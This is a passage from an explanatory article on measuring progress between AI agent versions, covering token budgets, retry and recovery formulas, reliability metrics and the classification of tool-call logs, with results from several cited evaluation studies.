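Reach rose on all six benchmarks, reliability on five and token efficiency on four. According to the paper, reach and reliability account for most of the progress between generations. That is fair as a count of benchmarks, but the token savings can be large. The newest model solves a capture-the-flag task with a quarter of the tokens, which matters to whoever pays for the run.

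Reach rose more on harder tasks in the capture-the-flag set, FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench 2. On a capture-the-flag task where the other models' success rate is 20 points below average, the fitted rise is about 64 points instead of 49.

Newer models solve harder tasks, which take more tokens, and this could make a new model look less efficient than it is. The paper therefore repeats the efficiency regression on only the tasks that every model solved at least twice. On these shared tasks, the newest models used 60% fewer output tokens on capture-the-flag (27 of 71 tasks), 39% fewer on Terminal-Bench 2 (50 of 86), 22% fewer on SWE-bench Pro (71 of 100) and 37% fewer on HealthBench (22 of 100), so the savings on these four benchmarks are real. Humanity's Last Exam again showed no significant change, and FrontierMath had only four shared tasks, too few for the calculation. The paper doesn't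 repeat the check for reliability, where a changing set of solved tasks can also distort the comparison.

The regressions have two weaknesses for comparing a particular pair of versions. First, they put two developers' models on one timeline. Each GPT model in the main experiment came out one to three months after the Claude model of the same generation, so a lasting difference between the families would partly look like progress over time. Second, the significance tests account for the choice of tasks but not the choice of the six models, so another six might give different coefficients.

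The averages also hide losses. According to AISI, newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark. An evaluator comparing two versions should list those tasks separately, because people who do similar work may get less reliable results from the newer model even if its average is higher.

### Trends that depend on the budget

The token budget affects the apparent speed of progress as well as each model's score. AISI tracks cyber ability with an 80% time horizon, which is how long a task can take a skilled person while a model still has an 80% chance of completing it. At 2.5 million tokens per task, AISI had estimated that this horizon doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. For models released over the past year, AISI reports in the blog post a trend about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task. A 60% faster rate would shorten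 a 4.7-month doubling time to about 2.9 months. AISI doesn't give this figure, and its two estimates cover different periods, so it only illustrates the size of the effect.

The trend is steeper because a larger budget helps newer models more. At the frontier, increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the estimated horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. An older model whose curve has already flattened gains little from the same increase, so the gap between older and newer models widens.

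Small token budgets distorted scores less a year or two ago. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), most models stopped improving far below their token limits, so a higher limit would hardly have changed their scores. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published with the security company Irregular in March 2026, dates the change in cybersecurity to models from November 2025 onwards. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points to these models' success rate, and about 8% of AISI's tasks were first solved between 10 and 50 million tokens. A fixed limit that barely affected the first models in a series can therefore lower the scores of the latest ones and make progress look slower than it is.

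Low token budgets affect long tasks first. On The Last Ones, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model finished the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. At 10 million, a version that could finish with a larger budget would get the same result as one that couldn't.

### Choosing a measure

Publishing the two curves is best, but readers usually want one number. METR's note compares several such numbers, three of which are common. Score at a fixed budget, the usual benchmark figure, is the success rate a version reaches within a chosen budget. Budget at a fixed score is the amount a version needs to reach a chosen success rate, say 40%. Score at the plateau is the success rate at which a larger budget no longer helps noticeably.

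These measures can disagree about which version is ahead. In an invented example, the old version solves 40% of tasks within 1 million tokens, 48% within 2 million and 50% within 4 million or more. The new version solves 25% within 1 million, 40% within 2 million, 52% within 4 million, 60% within 8 million and 64% within 16 million or more.

| Measure | Old version | New version | Ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
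| Score at 2 million tokens | 48% | 40% | Old |
| Score at 8 million tokens | 50% | 60% | New |
| Tokens needed for 40% | 1 million | 2 million | Old |
| Tokens needed for 60% | never gets there | 8 million | New |
| Score at the plateau | 50% | 64% | New |

A buyer with a small budget would be better off with the old version, while a safety evaluator would look at the 64%.

Each measure also fails in some cases. Score at fixed spending is enough to compare two versions if both curves flatten early. Otherwise, the result depends on the budget chosen. Small budgets can still help distinguish strong models that would all solve nearly everything with a larger one. METR quotes AISI as finding that, without the cap of 2.5 million tokens, success rates became too high to calculate a time horizon. Spending at fixed score has no finite value for a version that never reaches the target. Score at the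 plateau can't be measured when the curve is still rising at the largest affordable budget, as on the capture-the-flag tasks.

New versions solve some tasks that the old ones might not solve with any number of tokens, so the number of tokens needed to reach an old score can't capture all the progress. That number would be enough if each generation did exactly what the last one did with half the tokens, because its curve would keep the same shape and shift left. The reach results above are evidence that the change is not just a shift.

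AISI and Irregular also suggest measuring cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. It is high at small budgets because hardly any runs succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again because the extra tokens go mostly to runs that have already made a fatal error. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a sensible choice for someone who wants results cheaply, and it can differ between versions.

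Token counts alone can mislead about cost. On *OpenRUA*'s robot tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest price per token among the models compared but cost $93.3 per success, against $18.9 and $11.2 for the others, because cost per success also depends on how long runs last and how often they succeed. For GPT-6 Astra, higher reasoning effort raised the median output per turn from 90 to 122 tokens but lowered the average cost of a run from $11.8 to $10.0.

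### Longer tasks or more search

If a new version uses four times as many tokens as the old one and scores higher, it may have searched longer on the same problems, or it may have used more tokens because it now completes bigger tasks. Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, argues that these need separate treatment. Gains from completing longer tasks at the same rate of spending can continue, but gains from spending more on the same task can't continue for long, because the agent eventually costs more than a person.

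Dividing the agent's cost by what a person would cost on the same task shows whether a gain came from heavier spending. If a person costs $100 an hour and the old version does one-hour tasks for $2, it costs 2% as much as the person. A new version that does four-hour tasks for $8 spends four times as much but still costs 2%. If it instead spends $8 on one-hour tasks that the old version failed, the share rises to 8%, and the gain came from heavier spending. Greenblatt thinks most recent progress is probably of the first kind.

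AISI's blog post has evidence that supports him. For 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own cyber tasks, AISI took the fewest tokens that any observed agent had needed and compared them with the time a skilled person takes. The tokens rise as a power of human time, with an exponent between roughly 0.7 and 1.0. At 1.0, a task ten times as long needs ten times the tokens. At 0.7 it needs about five times, so the tokens per hour of human work fall as tasks get longer. (The post's rule of thumb, thousands of tokens for a minute's task, millions for an hour's and billions for a week's, implies faster growth than these exponents comfortably allow.)

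This relationship covers only tasks that some agent solved, so it leaves out those on which every agent searched for a long time and failed. That makes the result look better than it is. It also compares different tasks with one another, whereas comparing versions requires running both on the same tasks. The shared-task results from McFadyen and colleagues partly fill that gap. On four benchmarks, the newer models used fewer output tokens on the tasks that all models could solve, so longer searches on those tasks don't explain their gains. More search is a more likely explanation on Humanity's Last Exam. Its questions need no tools or long sequences of actions, yet scores rose by 11.9 points between 64,000 and 5 million tokens, and repeated answers accounted for much of the token use.

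An agent on a long run can also reach a point where it would do better to start again. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) measured when this happens on 14 open-ended problems, such as packing shapes or speeding up code for graphics processors, where every submission gets a numerical score and nobody knows the best possible one. The study tested four agents, including Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Opus 4.8, in five sessions per problem of up to 100 million tokens each.

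The comparison across problems uses Elo ratings, which turn wins and losses into points. On this scale, taking the best of several independent attempts gains 400 points for each tenfold increase in tokens, on any problem where all attempts use the same number of tokens and ties don't occur. The best of ten attempts beats a single further attempt in 10 cases out of 11, because each of the eleven is equally likely to be the best. Those odds of 10 to 1 correspond to 400 Elo points.

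Several agents gained faster than this at small budgets, so continuing a session was better than starting a new one. At the largest budgets, with all problems pooled, every agent gained more slowly. On one packing problem, three sessions that shared 100 million tokens beat one long session by 264 points, equivalent to winning about 82% of comparisons. Liu and colleagues resumed any agent that stopped before the target, so some of the slow late progress may come from work the agent would not have done on its own. Their problems also have no point at which they count as solved, unlike a bug, which is either fixed or not.

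For tasks with a clear point of success, the spread of token counts within a single task can help show whether an agent succeeded through retries. If it made independent tries until one happened to work, those counts would vary widely. One run in ten would succeed within about 0.1 times the average number of tokens, and one in ten would need more than 2.3 times the average, a ratio of 22. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, looked at two agent evaluations and found a narrow spread on the logarithmic scale. Success on a given task tends to come at a characteristic number of tokens, so the curve of success rate against token budget looks like a fairly steep S. The smooth curve for a whole benchmark rises because a larger budget is enough to solve more of the tasks.

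This makes it unlikely that blind retrying is the main use of extra tokens, and it is consistent with longer tasks taking more work. It doesn't rule out search, because an agent that tests 200 possible weaknesses in order would also use a fairly predictable number of tokens. A reader would need its log to see what the tokens were used for.

Looking at tasks one by one also reduces the number of tokens needed to compare versions. Jorgensen and colleagues could tell successive generations apart by fitting their model to 20 runs with a limit of 1 million tokens each, or at most 20 million tokens in total. The full evaluation takes five runs on each of 107 tasks at up to 50 million tokens per run, or almost 27 billion in total. But it is hard to predict which tasks a new model will unlock, so the smaller test can show that a new version differs from the old one but not how high its curve will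 go.

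## Separating first-attempt success from success by retrying

An agent uses part of a larger token budget to try again after failures. A log of the answers it submits shows how much of a model version's pass rate comes from first attempts and how much from retries.

### Logging and scoring submissions

For each submission, the evaluator saves the answer, the tokens used so far, the result of the check and any feedback the agent received. Suppose an agent submits a wrong answer after 0.4 million tokens, the right one after 0.9 million and another wrong one after 1.3 million. The run fails if the evaluator scores the first or last submission, and passes if it scores the best one, which came after one failed try.

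Over many runs, the first-submission score measures how often a version is right on the first try. The last-submission score measures what a user would get by waiting for the agent to finish. The best-submission score can't be lower than either, but it is only useful to someone who can recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. A good test suite can do this for a code change, but for a medical question the user would often need to know the answer already.

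In their main results, McFadyen and colleagues use the answer key to pick out the best submission, so the model doesn't have to recognise which of its answers is best. When they rescored the runs without feedback using only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. They report no drop on SWE-bench Pro, but this can only be true of last submissions, because first submissions there scored 12.7 points below the best. In a small pilot, a language model that chose among the submissions recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

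A checker that makes mistakes limits what retries can achieve. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, analyse agents that stop at the first answer their checker accepts. Let ρ be the share of answers the checker rejects and α the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the tries are independent, the agent ends with a right answer within R tries with probability

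(1 − ρ^R) × (1 − α)

If each try has a 50% chance of producing an accepted answer (ρ = 0.5) and 10% of accepted answers are wrong (α = 0.1), the success rate is 45% with one try, 67.5% with two and 87% with five, and it never exceeds 90%. More tries leave fewer runs without an accepted answer, but the same share of accepted answers is wrong.

Most coding benchmarks accept one submission, so the agent retries within the run by editing the code, running tests and editing again when they fail. An evaluator can separate these attempts by saving the code each time the agent runs tests, then grading the saved copies with the hidden tests after the run. This is approximate because agents sometimes run tests before finishing a change. If an agent is allowed several submissions, it may submit a rough draft first, which lowers its first-submission score. Of 61 sources that McFadyen and colleagues surveyed,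 28 don't state how many submissions a run could make.

### The recovery formula

Let f be the share of runs that succeed on the first attempt and r the share of first failures that the agent later recovers. A run passes if it succeeds at once, or if it fails at first (probability 1 − f) and then recovers, so the pass rate is

P = f + (1 − f) × r

If the agent makes n independent retries after a failure, each with success chance q, all of them fail with probability (1 − q)^n. The recovered share is then

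r = 1 − (1 − q)^n

Here are two invented versions of a model:

| | Version A | Version B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First-attempt success f | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Success chance per retry q | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Retries n | 1 | 2 |
| Recovered share r | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Pass rate P | 0.600 | 0.712 |

Version B gains 11.2 points. How much of this comes from first attempts depends on which change one makes first. Raising f while r is still 0.20 adds 4.0 points, but raising it after r has reached 0.36 adds only 3.2, because more of those runs would have recovered anyway. Using average values avoids the choice:

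change in P = (change in f) × (1 − average r) + (change in r) × (1 − average f)

The first term is 0.05 × 0.72, or 3.6 points. The second is 0.16 × 0.475, or 7.6 points. Since q is 0.20 for both versions, all 7.6 points come from the extra retry.

That retry may be due to the model or to the test. If the harness allowed both versions two retries and A stopped after one, B is more persistent. If the evaluator raised the limit between releases, the 7.6 points come from the higher limit, not the model. With two retries, A would score 68%, and B's lead would shrink to 3.2 points.

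To measure persistence, an evaluator can split r into the share of failures that the agent retries and the share of those retries that work. *Persistent Memory and Iterative Improvement in an LLM Agent for Chinese-Character Drawing* (2026) does this for several configurations of a drawing agent. One retried 34.6% of its failures and recovered 25.2% of those. Another retried 25.9% and recovered 37.9%. Multiplying the two shares gives similar overall recovery, about 9% and 10% of first failures. The second configuration isn't necessarily better at repairing its work, because the agent chose which failures to retry and may have picked the easy ones. The difference in recovery rates could also be due to chance (p = 0.063).

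Recovery rates are noisy because they are calculated only from the runs that failed at first. With 500 tasks, f = 0.50 and r = 0.20, the 95% margin of error on r is about ±5 percentage points.

### When retries depend on one another

The formula for P always holds, but the one for r assumes that every retry has the same chance of success, whatever happened before. Real retries break this assumption in two ways.

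First, tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose half the tasks that an agent fails at first have a 40% chance of success on each retry, and the other half have none. The average q is 0.20, so the formula predicts that two retries will recover 36% of the failures. They actually recover 32%. With ten retries, the prediction is 89%, although the agent can never recover more than 50%.

This also means f alone can't predict how much retries will add. In arithmetic experiments with up to 32 attempts per problem, Liu and colleagues found that models with similar first-attempt accuracy could solve very different shares of the problems.

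Second, a failed attempt can change the next one. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, argues that a model is more likely to make further errors when the text it rereads contains failed work. His formula is the one above with a lower success chance for retries than for the first attempt. His main evidence is a report by the company Verdent that its coding agent solved 76.1% of SWE-bench Verified in one attempt and 81.2% within three consecutive attempts. If each attempt had an independent 76.1% chance of success, three attempts would have solved 98.6%. The formula matches the observed 81.2% if each retry has an 11.3% chance of success.

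This close fit is weak evidence, because Yang chose that value to match the single result it explains. Task difficulty could produce the same pattern. Yang's data include an agent that started afresh each time, so no failed work could influence the next attempt. It solved 33.2% of tasks in one attempt and 49.5% in at least one of five, compared with a predicted 86.7%. Yang attributes this gap to difficulty but doesn't separate difficulty from contamination in the Verdent figures. He also concludes that clearing the failed attempt from the model's context always helps, but this follows from his assumption that failures do harm. In *DecompGym*, retries that received the failed code and a diagnosis succeeded more often than fresh starts.

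An evaluator can avoid the assumption of independence by measuring each retry separately:

r = 1 − (1 − q₁) × (1 − q₂) × … × (1 − qₙ)

Here q₁ is the share of first failures that the first retry solves, q₂ is the share of the remaining failures that the second retry solves, and so on. Runs that give up stay in the count as failures. If q₁ is 0.25 and q₂ is 0.10, r is 0.325. This version is exact even if the retries depend on one another. If the values fall from one retry to the next, either fewer of the remaining tasks are solvable or the retries are getting worse. Comparing the retries with fresh starts on the same tasks helps tell which.

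### What resubmission added on five benchmarks

After each submission that didn't end the run, McFadyen and colleagues asked the model to refine its answer or try a substantially different approach. The table shows how much the share of solved runs rose from the first submission to the best one. The last two columns give f and r for the runs with feedback, estimated from the paper's gains and final success rates. For HealthBench, which gives partial credit, a run counts as solved if its best score is above the median of 0.38.

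| Benchmark | Gain without feedback (points) | Gain with feedback (points) | First submission right (f) | First failures recovered (r) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 | 57% | 18% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 8.4 | 12.4 | 53% | 27% |
| HealthBench Hard | 12.7 | 15.7 | 35% | 24% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | 53% | 34% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 | 24% | 33% |

Resubmission raises scores by between 6.4 points (FrontierMath) and 17.3 points (Humanity's Last Exam), averaged over both conditions. These gains are larger than many of the differences between successive model versions.

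Correctness feedback made a statistically significant difference to eventual success on only two benchmarks, Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-bench Pro. On the exam, it nearly tripled the gain. A model that learns its answer is wrong can rule it out and try another, which is why the researchers had removed the multiple-choice questions. Successful runs with feedback needed at least as many submissions as those without it, and slightly more on these two benchmarks, so the feedback seems to have kept models searching when they would otherwise have settled on a wrong answer.

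The gains without feedback still depend on using the answer key to pick the best submission. SWE-bench Pro is an exception if, as reported, last submissions there score as well as the best ones. In that case, the agents improved their own work by 12.7 points when they were only prompted to reconsider it and had no outside information about whether it was right. This is good evidence that they can correct themselves, although reconsidering also used more tokens.

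Models made far fewer useful submissions than the 999 that the rules allowed. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-bench Pro, three or four submissions were enough for 90% of the gain, and 92% to 100% of the runs without feedback ended because the model kept giving the same answer. Humanity's Last Exam needed 12 or 13 submissions to reach 90%. Terminal-Bench needed 5 with feedback and 14 without, and about a third of its runs without feedback ran out of tokens. The n in the recovery formula therefore depends partly on the model, so two versions under the same limit can have different values of n.

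It is unclear whether newer models gain less from resubmission. The researchers calculated the rank correlation between models' gains and their release dates using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if every newer model gains more than every older one and −1 if every newer model gains less. The strongest correlation was −0.47, on Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, where the newer model gained less in 11 of the 15 pairs. With only six models, a random order would give a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, about 27% of the time.

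| Benchmark | τ without feedback | τ with feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath | −0.28 | +0.20 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | −0.28 | −0.20 |
| HealthBench Hard | +0.33 | +0.20 |
| SWE-bench Pro | +0.07 | +0.07 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | −0.47 | −0.07 |

The gain can also fall when newer models recover just as well as older ones. It equals (1 − f) × r, so if r stays the same, the gain shrinks as first attempts improve. If f rises from 0.40 to 0.70 while r stays at 0.30, the gain halves from 18 points to 9. McFadyen and colleagues give this explanation, noting that newer models leave less room for improvement. To find out whether recovery has changed, an evaluator has to compare r across model versions.

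### One long run or several short ones

The same token budget can cover one long run or several independent short ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two by dividing a fixed total budget equally among one, two, five or ten runs and counting a task as solved if any run solved it. Each run could still resubmit within its share. The scores below are averages over the six models at the full budget.

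| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs | Difference (points) | Total tokens at which ten runs pull ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | +2.8 | 9 to 10 million |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 65.7% | 72.0% | +6.3 | 5 to 10 million |
| SWE-bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | +2.8 | 23 to 30 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | +18.9 | about 219,000 |
| HealthBench Hard | 50.1% | 78.4% | +28.3 | about 23,000 |

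When an answer takes little work, splitting even a small budget across ten runs gives better results. On coding and mathematics tasks, an agent first has to read files or carry out calculations, so each run uses up its tenth of a small budget before it finishes.

Ten runs also give a faulty grader ten chances to accept a wrong answer. On Humanity's Last Exam this hardly matters, because the grading model accepted only one of 2,186 answers that two stronger models agreed were wrong. On HealthBench, the grading model's scores had a typical error of about 0.24 on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 1. One score above the threshold is enough to count as a success, and a noisy score is more likely to cross it in ten runs than in one. McFadyen and colleagues argue that errors in both directions cancel out, but that applies to an average, not to the best of ten scores. Some of the 28-point difference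 on HealthBench may therefore be grading noise.

The advantage of several runs was smaller for newer models on all five benchmarks, with τ between −0.33 and −0.73. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long one, as did Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench. This fits with newer models making better use of a long run, so an evaluator who gives each version ten short runs may understate the newer version's progress. The evidence is only suggestive, because the same six models appear in every comparison and FrontierMath has only twelve tasks.

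### Reliability in the Princeton study

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports much less progress in reliability than AISI does. The study covered 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted every task five times. The tasks were the 165 in GAIA, which require web browsing and work with files, and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench (the other 24 were dropped because of errors in the tasks or their answers). Over 24 months, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly, with a moderate gain on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA.

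According to Princeton's *Key Findings*, a web summary of the study, the gap between pass@k and pass^k is substantial for every model. With five runs per task, the gap between pass@5 and pass^5 is the share of tasks with at least one success and at least one failure.

AISI's finding that newer models solve the tasks within their reach more reliably is compatible with this, because it concerns success rates on those tasks only. Rabanser and colleagues measure outcome consistency on all tasks, as

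(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of a task's runs that succeeded. They average this over the tasks. A task that always succeeds scores 1, and so does a task that always fails. One with an even split scores 0.

| Change in successes out of five | Change in success rate (points) | Change in consistency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 → 3 | +60 | 1 → 0.04 |
| 2 → 3 | +20 | 0.04 → 0.04 |
| 1 → 4 | +60 | 0.36 → 0.36 |
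| 4 → 5 | +20 | 0.36 → 1 |

A model that fails a task every time counts as perfectly consistent on it, so a model that begins to solve hard tasks some of the time becomes less consistent by this measure. The gap between pass@k and pass^k also widens, because a task solved in only some of five attempts counts towards pass@5 but not pass^5. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task, but smaller models failing the same tasks every time may also help explain the result.

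The overall reliability score averages consistency, predictability (how well a model's stated confidence matches its results) and robustness to faults and rewording. Outcome consistency is one of three equal parts of the consistency score, so it makes up only a ninth of the overall score. The other two parts measure how much an agent's actions and costs vary between runs, so a model that solved every task in every run would still lose points if it took different routes.

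The AISI and Princeton tests also differed. AISI let models resubmit, often with correctness feedback, and required only one correct submission, so a model with unreliable first answers can still reliably succeed in the end. The Princeton study uses other tasks and harnesses, and includes older and smaller models. An early preprint of that study miscalculated outcome consistency, so the version published at ICML in 2026 is the better source for that measure.

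Pass^k is the better guide for an agent that works unattended, while the success rate that rises with retries matters more to a programmer who reviews each suggestion and can ask again.

### Whether retrying counts as capability

Critics of retrying point out that anyone can raise a score by paying for more attempts. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) made this case with deliberately simple baselines on HumanEval, the 164 programming problems that Chen and colleagues had used. One baseline ran GPT-4 again when its code failed the example tests. The warming baseline also raised the temperature with each attempt. The escalation baseline started with a cheap model and moved to stronger ones after failures.

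| Baseline | Problems solved | Cost for all 164 problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retry (GPT-4) | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Warming (GPT-4) | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 |

If a plain loop reaches 92%, a more elaborate agent has to beat that figure at a similar cost before we can credit its design. HumanEval is far too easy for current models, but the argument doesn't depend on the benchmark.

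Later work has applied it to agents that use tools, where a new attempt often repeats a series of searches. *What Moves the Pareto Frontier in Tool-Using Agents?* (Simhadri, 2026) compared several ways of using extra tokens with Gemini 2.5 Flash. On HotPotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles, having the agent criticise its own work and retry up to six times raised accuracy from 38.3% to 46.0% and used about five times the tokens of a single attempt. A majority vote among three attempts reached 44.4% with three times the tokens.

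The retrying agent had an unfair advantage because the evaluator stopped it as soon as its answer matched the answer key. As Simhadri notes, this overstates the agent's accuracy in real use and understates its cost. The problem is worst on FEVER, a fact-checking benchmark where retries raised accuracy from 62.2% to 78.4%. FEVER has only three possible answers, so an agent that gave a different answer each time would reach the right one by the third attempt.

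Defenders of retrying reply that recovering from a failure is a skill. Programmers rarely get a change right the first time, and they are expected to read the error message and fix the problem. An agent that can do the same under unchanged rules is more useful than one that can't. Results from another of Simhadri's methods support this. The model made one attempt, then reviewed its reasoning and could revise its answer, without seeing the answer key or making new tool calls. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this raised accuracy from 75.7% to 85.9% with only 28% more tokens. On HotPotQA, accuracy rose 0.9 points, too little to distinguish from chance, perhaps because the model couldn't look up missing facts.

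Retrying well also means checking whether an action that seemed to fail took effect before repeating it. If a request to book a flight times out, the booking may still have gone through, and a second request could create another one. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) therefore records two kinds of bad retry. In the first, the repeated action takes effect twice. In the second, the agent repeats the action without checking but happens to do no harm. An agent can make either mistake and still pass the task's own test.

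Whether a retry should count toward a model's score depends on what it relies on. Agents can use tests, compilers and error messages in real work, so recovery that uses them is a fair part of the score. McFadyen and colleagues likewise consider correctness feedback most realistic where such checks exist, and less so for open-ended expert questions. Gains from extra attempts that rely on luck or an answer key come from spending more on attempts, and an evaluator can give the older version the same number of them.

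A direct test of recovery skill compares how often an agent succeeds after a first failure when it continues with the feedback and when it starts afresh without it, using the same number of tokens. If version B recovers 36% of its failures by continuing and 25% by starting afresh, the extra attempts alone account for 25 percentage points, and using information from the failed attempt accounts for the other 11. If version A shows the same 11-point difference, B has not become better at learning from its failures.

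## Measuring exploration and repetition from action logs

Most of an agent's searching and retrying happens in its tool calls. To compare logs from two versions, an evaluator first needs to give equivalent calls the same name, because the same step looks different in each harness. Badertdinov and Golubev recorded how Claude Opus 4.7 edits files in two harnesses. In Claude Code, it made 92.4% of its edits with the built-in editing tool. In a general-purpose harness modelled on SWE-agent, it made 37.0% that way and 24.4% by redirecting shell output into a file. An evaluator who counted only editing-tool calls would wrongly conclude that the model edits much less in the second harness.

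### Turning commands into action types

A parser can label each action in a log using fixed rules. *Reference Tables*, from the software cooperative nilenso, lists one set of rules, and the first rule that matches a command determines its label. Take the command `bash -lc "cd /app && timeout 60 pytest tests/test_cart.py -k discount"`. The parser strips the shell wrapper, the change of directory and the time limit, which leaves `pytest`, a program that runs tests. The `-k` option restricts it to certain tests, so the parser labels the action a targeted test run. The rules use about 50 labels and leave less than 2% of steps unclassified across 1,460 runs, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each attempted 730 SWE-bench Pro tasks once.

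Some of these rules depend on file names. A new script counts as reproducing the bug if its name contains `repro` or `demo`, and as verification if its name contains `check` or starts with `test_`. Sonnet 4.5 created 2,633 files with test-like names, compared with 18 for GPT-5. GPT-5 created more files with reproduction-like names (463, compared with 157 for Sonnet 4.5). Naming habits may explain part of these differences.

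Badertdinov and Golubev, of the AI infrastructure company Nebius, wrote a parser for a larger collection of 143,209 trajectories. The trajectories come from 125 configurations of model, harness and settings, covering 117 models. The tasks are 860 Python issues from 413 projects, plus 111 tasks in five languages. The parser pairs each tool call with its output and records the operation (one of ten types, such as search, file reading or formal test), whether the target is a test file, the kind of change, and the way of reading.

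The audit of the parser used 500 actions, drawn after its rules were fixed, from runs that had not been used to develop them. Six language models labelled each action without seeing the parser's answer, and a label became the reference if at least five models agreed on it.

| Field | Parser agrees with the reference |
| --- | --- |
| Way of reading | 96.6% |
| Operation | 82.4% |
| Test file or not | 77.0% |
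| Kind of change | 68.8% |
| All four fields | 77.5% |

The parser therefore gets the operation wrong about one time in six. The error rate on ordinary logs may be lower, because the sample deliberately included many rare and ambiguous commands. But the six models may make the same mistakes, and no human checked their labels. The audit covers only single actions, so it doesn't validate measures that depend on a sequence, such as repeated failures.

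Parser errors matter most when they affect one version more than the other. If the new version edits files through Python scripts and the parser misses some of those edits, it will count fewer file changes even though the agent made just as many. An evaluator can check for this by labelling a few hundred actions from each version by hand and comparing the parser's error rates on the two versions.

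### Six measures on one run

Once every action has a type, the rest is counting. Suppose an agent that is fixing a bug takes these steps:

| Step | Action | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Search for the function | Found |
| 2 | Read the file | Read |
| 3 | Run the test | Fails |
| 4 | Run the same test | Fails |
| 5 | Edit the function | Saved |
| 6 | Run the same test | Fails |
| 7 | Edit the function | Saved |
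| 8 | Run the same test | Passes |
| 9 | Display all changes so far | Displayed |
| 10 | Submit | Run ends |

Badertdinov and Golubev use six measures, which have these values here:

| Measure | What counts | This run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total actions | Every attempted tool call except the submission, including malformed calls | 9 |
| Exploration share | Listing, searching and reading, as a share of executed actions of known type | 2/9, or 22% |
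| File changes | Changes to files other than tests, with no sign of failure | 2 |
| Test runs | Every start of a test framework, even if one command contains several | 4 |
| Consecutive repeated failures | A failure identical to the failed action just before it | 1 |
| Unproductive tail | Actions after the last counted file change or passing test | 1 |

Step 4 is the only repeated failure. Step 6 runs the same command and also fails, but it starts a new sequence because it follows the edit in step 5. If the agent had needed ten more rounds of editing and testing, the count would still be 1. The measure would also miss an agent that alternates between two failing commands. It is therefore a rough count of blind repeats. An evaluator who wants to know how often an agent tries a new fix has to count cycles of editing and testing instead.

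The tail in this run is step 9, where the agent reviews its own changes. Many programmers would call that good practice, so a long tail is not always waste. In a run with no counted file change and no passing test, every action is part of the tail. None of the six measures shows whether a step moved the code closer to a correct solution.

### Which repeats to count

A small change in the definition of a repeat can greatly change the result. In nilenso's data, Sonnet 4.5 ran a further check without having edited anything since the last one an average of 13.3 times per run, compared with 0.9 for GPT-5. Most of Sonnet's additional checks were different checks, and when only repeats of the same checking command are counted, the totals across all 730 runs are close, at 291 for Sonnet and 258 for GPT-5.

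A count of failed actions also mixes failed ideas with clumsy use of tools. nilenso's rules flag 19.9% of GPT-5's steps as failures, compared with 4.8% of Sonnet's, but 91.8% of GPT-5's failures came from trouble using the tools. In 1,125 steps, a stray closing brace at the end of the command caused a shell error, and in 968 the model called a patching command that the harness didn't have. Without such tool problems, failures make up about 1.6% of GPT-5's steps and 2.8% of Sonnet's. Sonnet's higher rate comes from failing tests, and it also ran far more tests.

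If a new version merely stopped adding the stray brace, its failures would drop sharply, and the evaluator could mistake this for cleaner work on the code. Counting tool errors, code errors and failed tests separately prevents that mistake.

Even an exact repeat can be useful. Plantenberg and Damonte log repeated file reads, unchanged retries and loops of tool failures, but they point out that an agent may have to reopen a file after a related edit. Rules can identify some of these cases. For example, nilenso labels reads of files that the agent has already edited, which happened about 3.8 times per run for Sonnet and 3.1 for GPT-5. Plantenberg and Damonte have a language model judge the remaining cases from the issue, the code change and the log, and they treat its answers as diagnostic signals rather than ground truth.

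### Sixty pairs with nearly equal scores

Badertdinov and Golubev used the six measures to test whether agents that solve about the same number of tasks also work in the same way. They compared every pair of configurations that shared a harness, used different models and had solve rates within one percentage point of each other on at least 50 shared tasks. The median difference in solve rate across these 60 pairs was 0.4 percentage points. For each measure, they compared the two agents task by task and calculated a 95% interval for the difference. A pair counted as different on a measure if the interval excluded zero.

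With six measures, some differences will appear by chance, so they also compared each configuration with itself. They took four of the configuration's five runs per task, split them in half 100 times, and applied the same test to the halves.

| Measures that differ | Two models with similar scores | Same model, split in half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least 1 | 100% | 30.53% |
| At least 2 | 100% | 6.40% |
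| At least 3 | 96.7% (58 of 60 pairs) | 0.78% |

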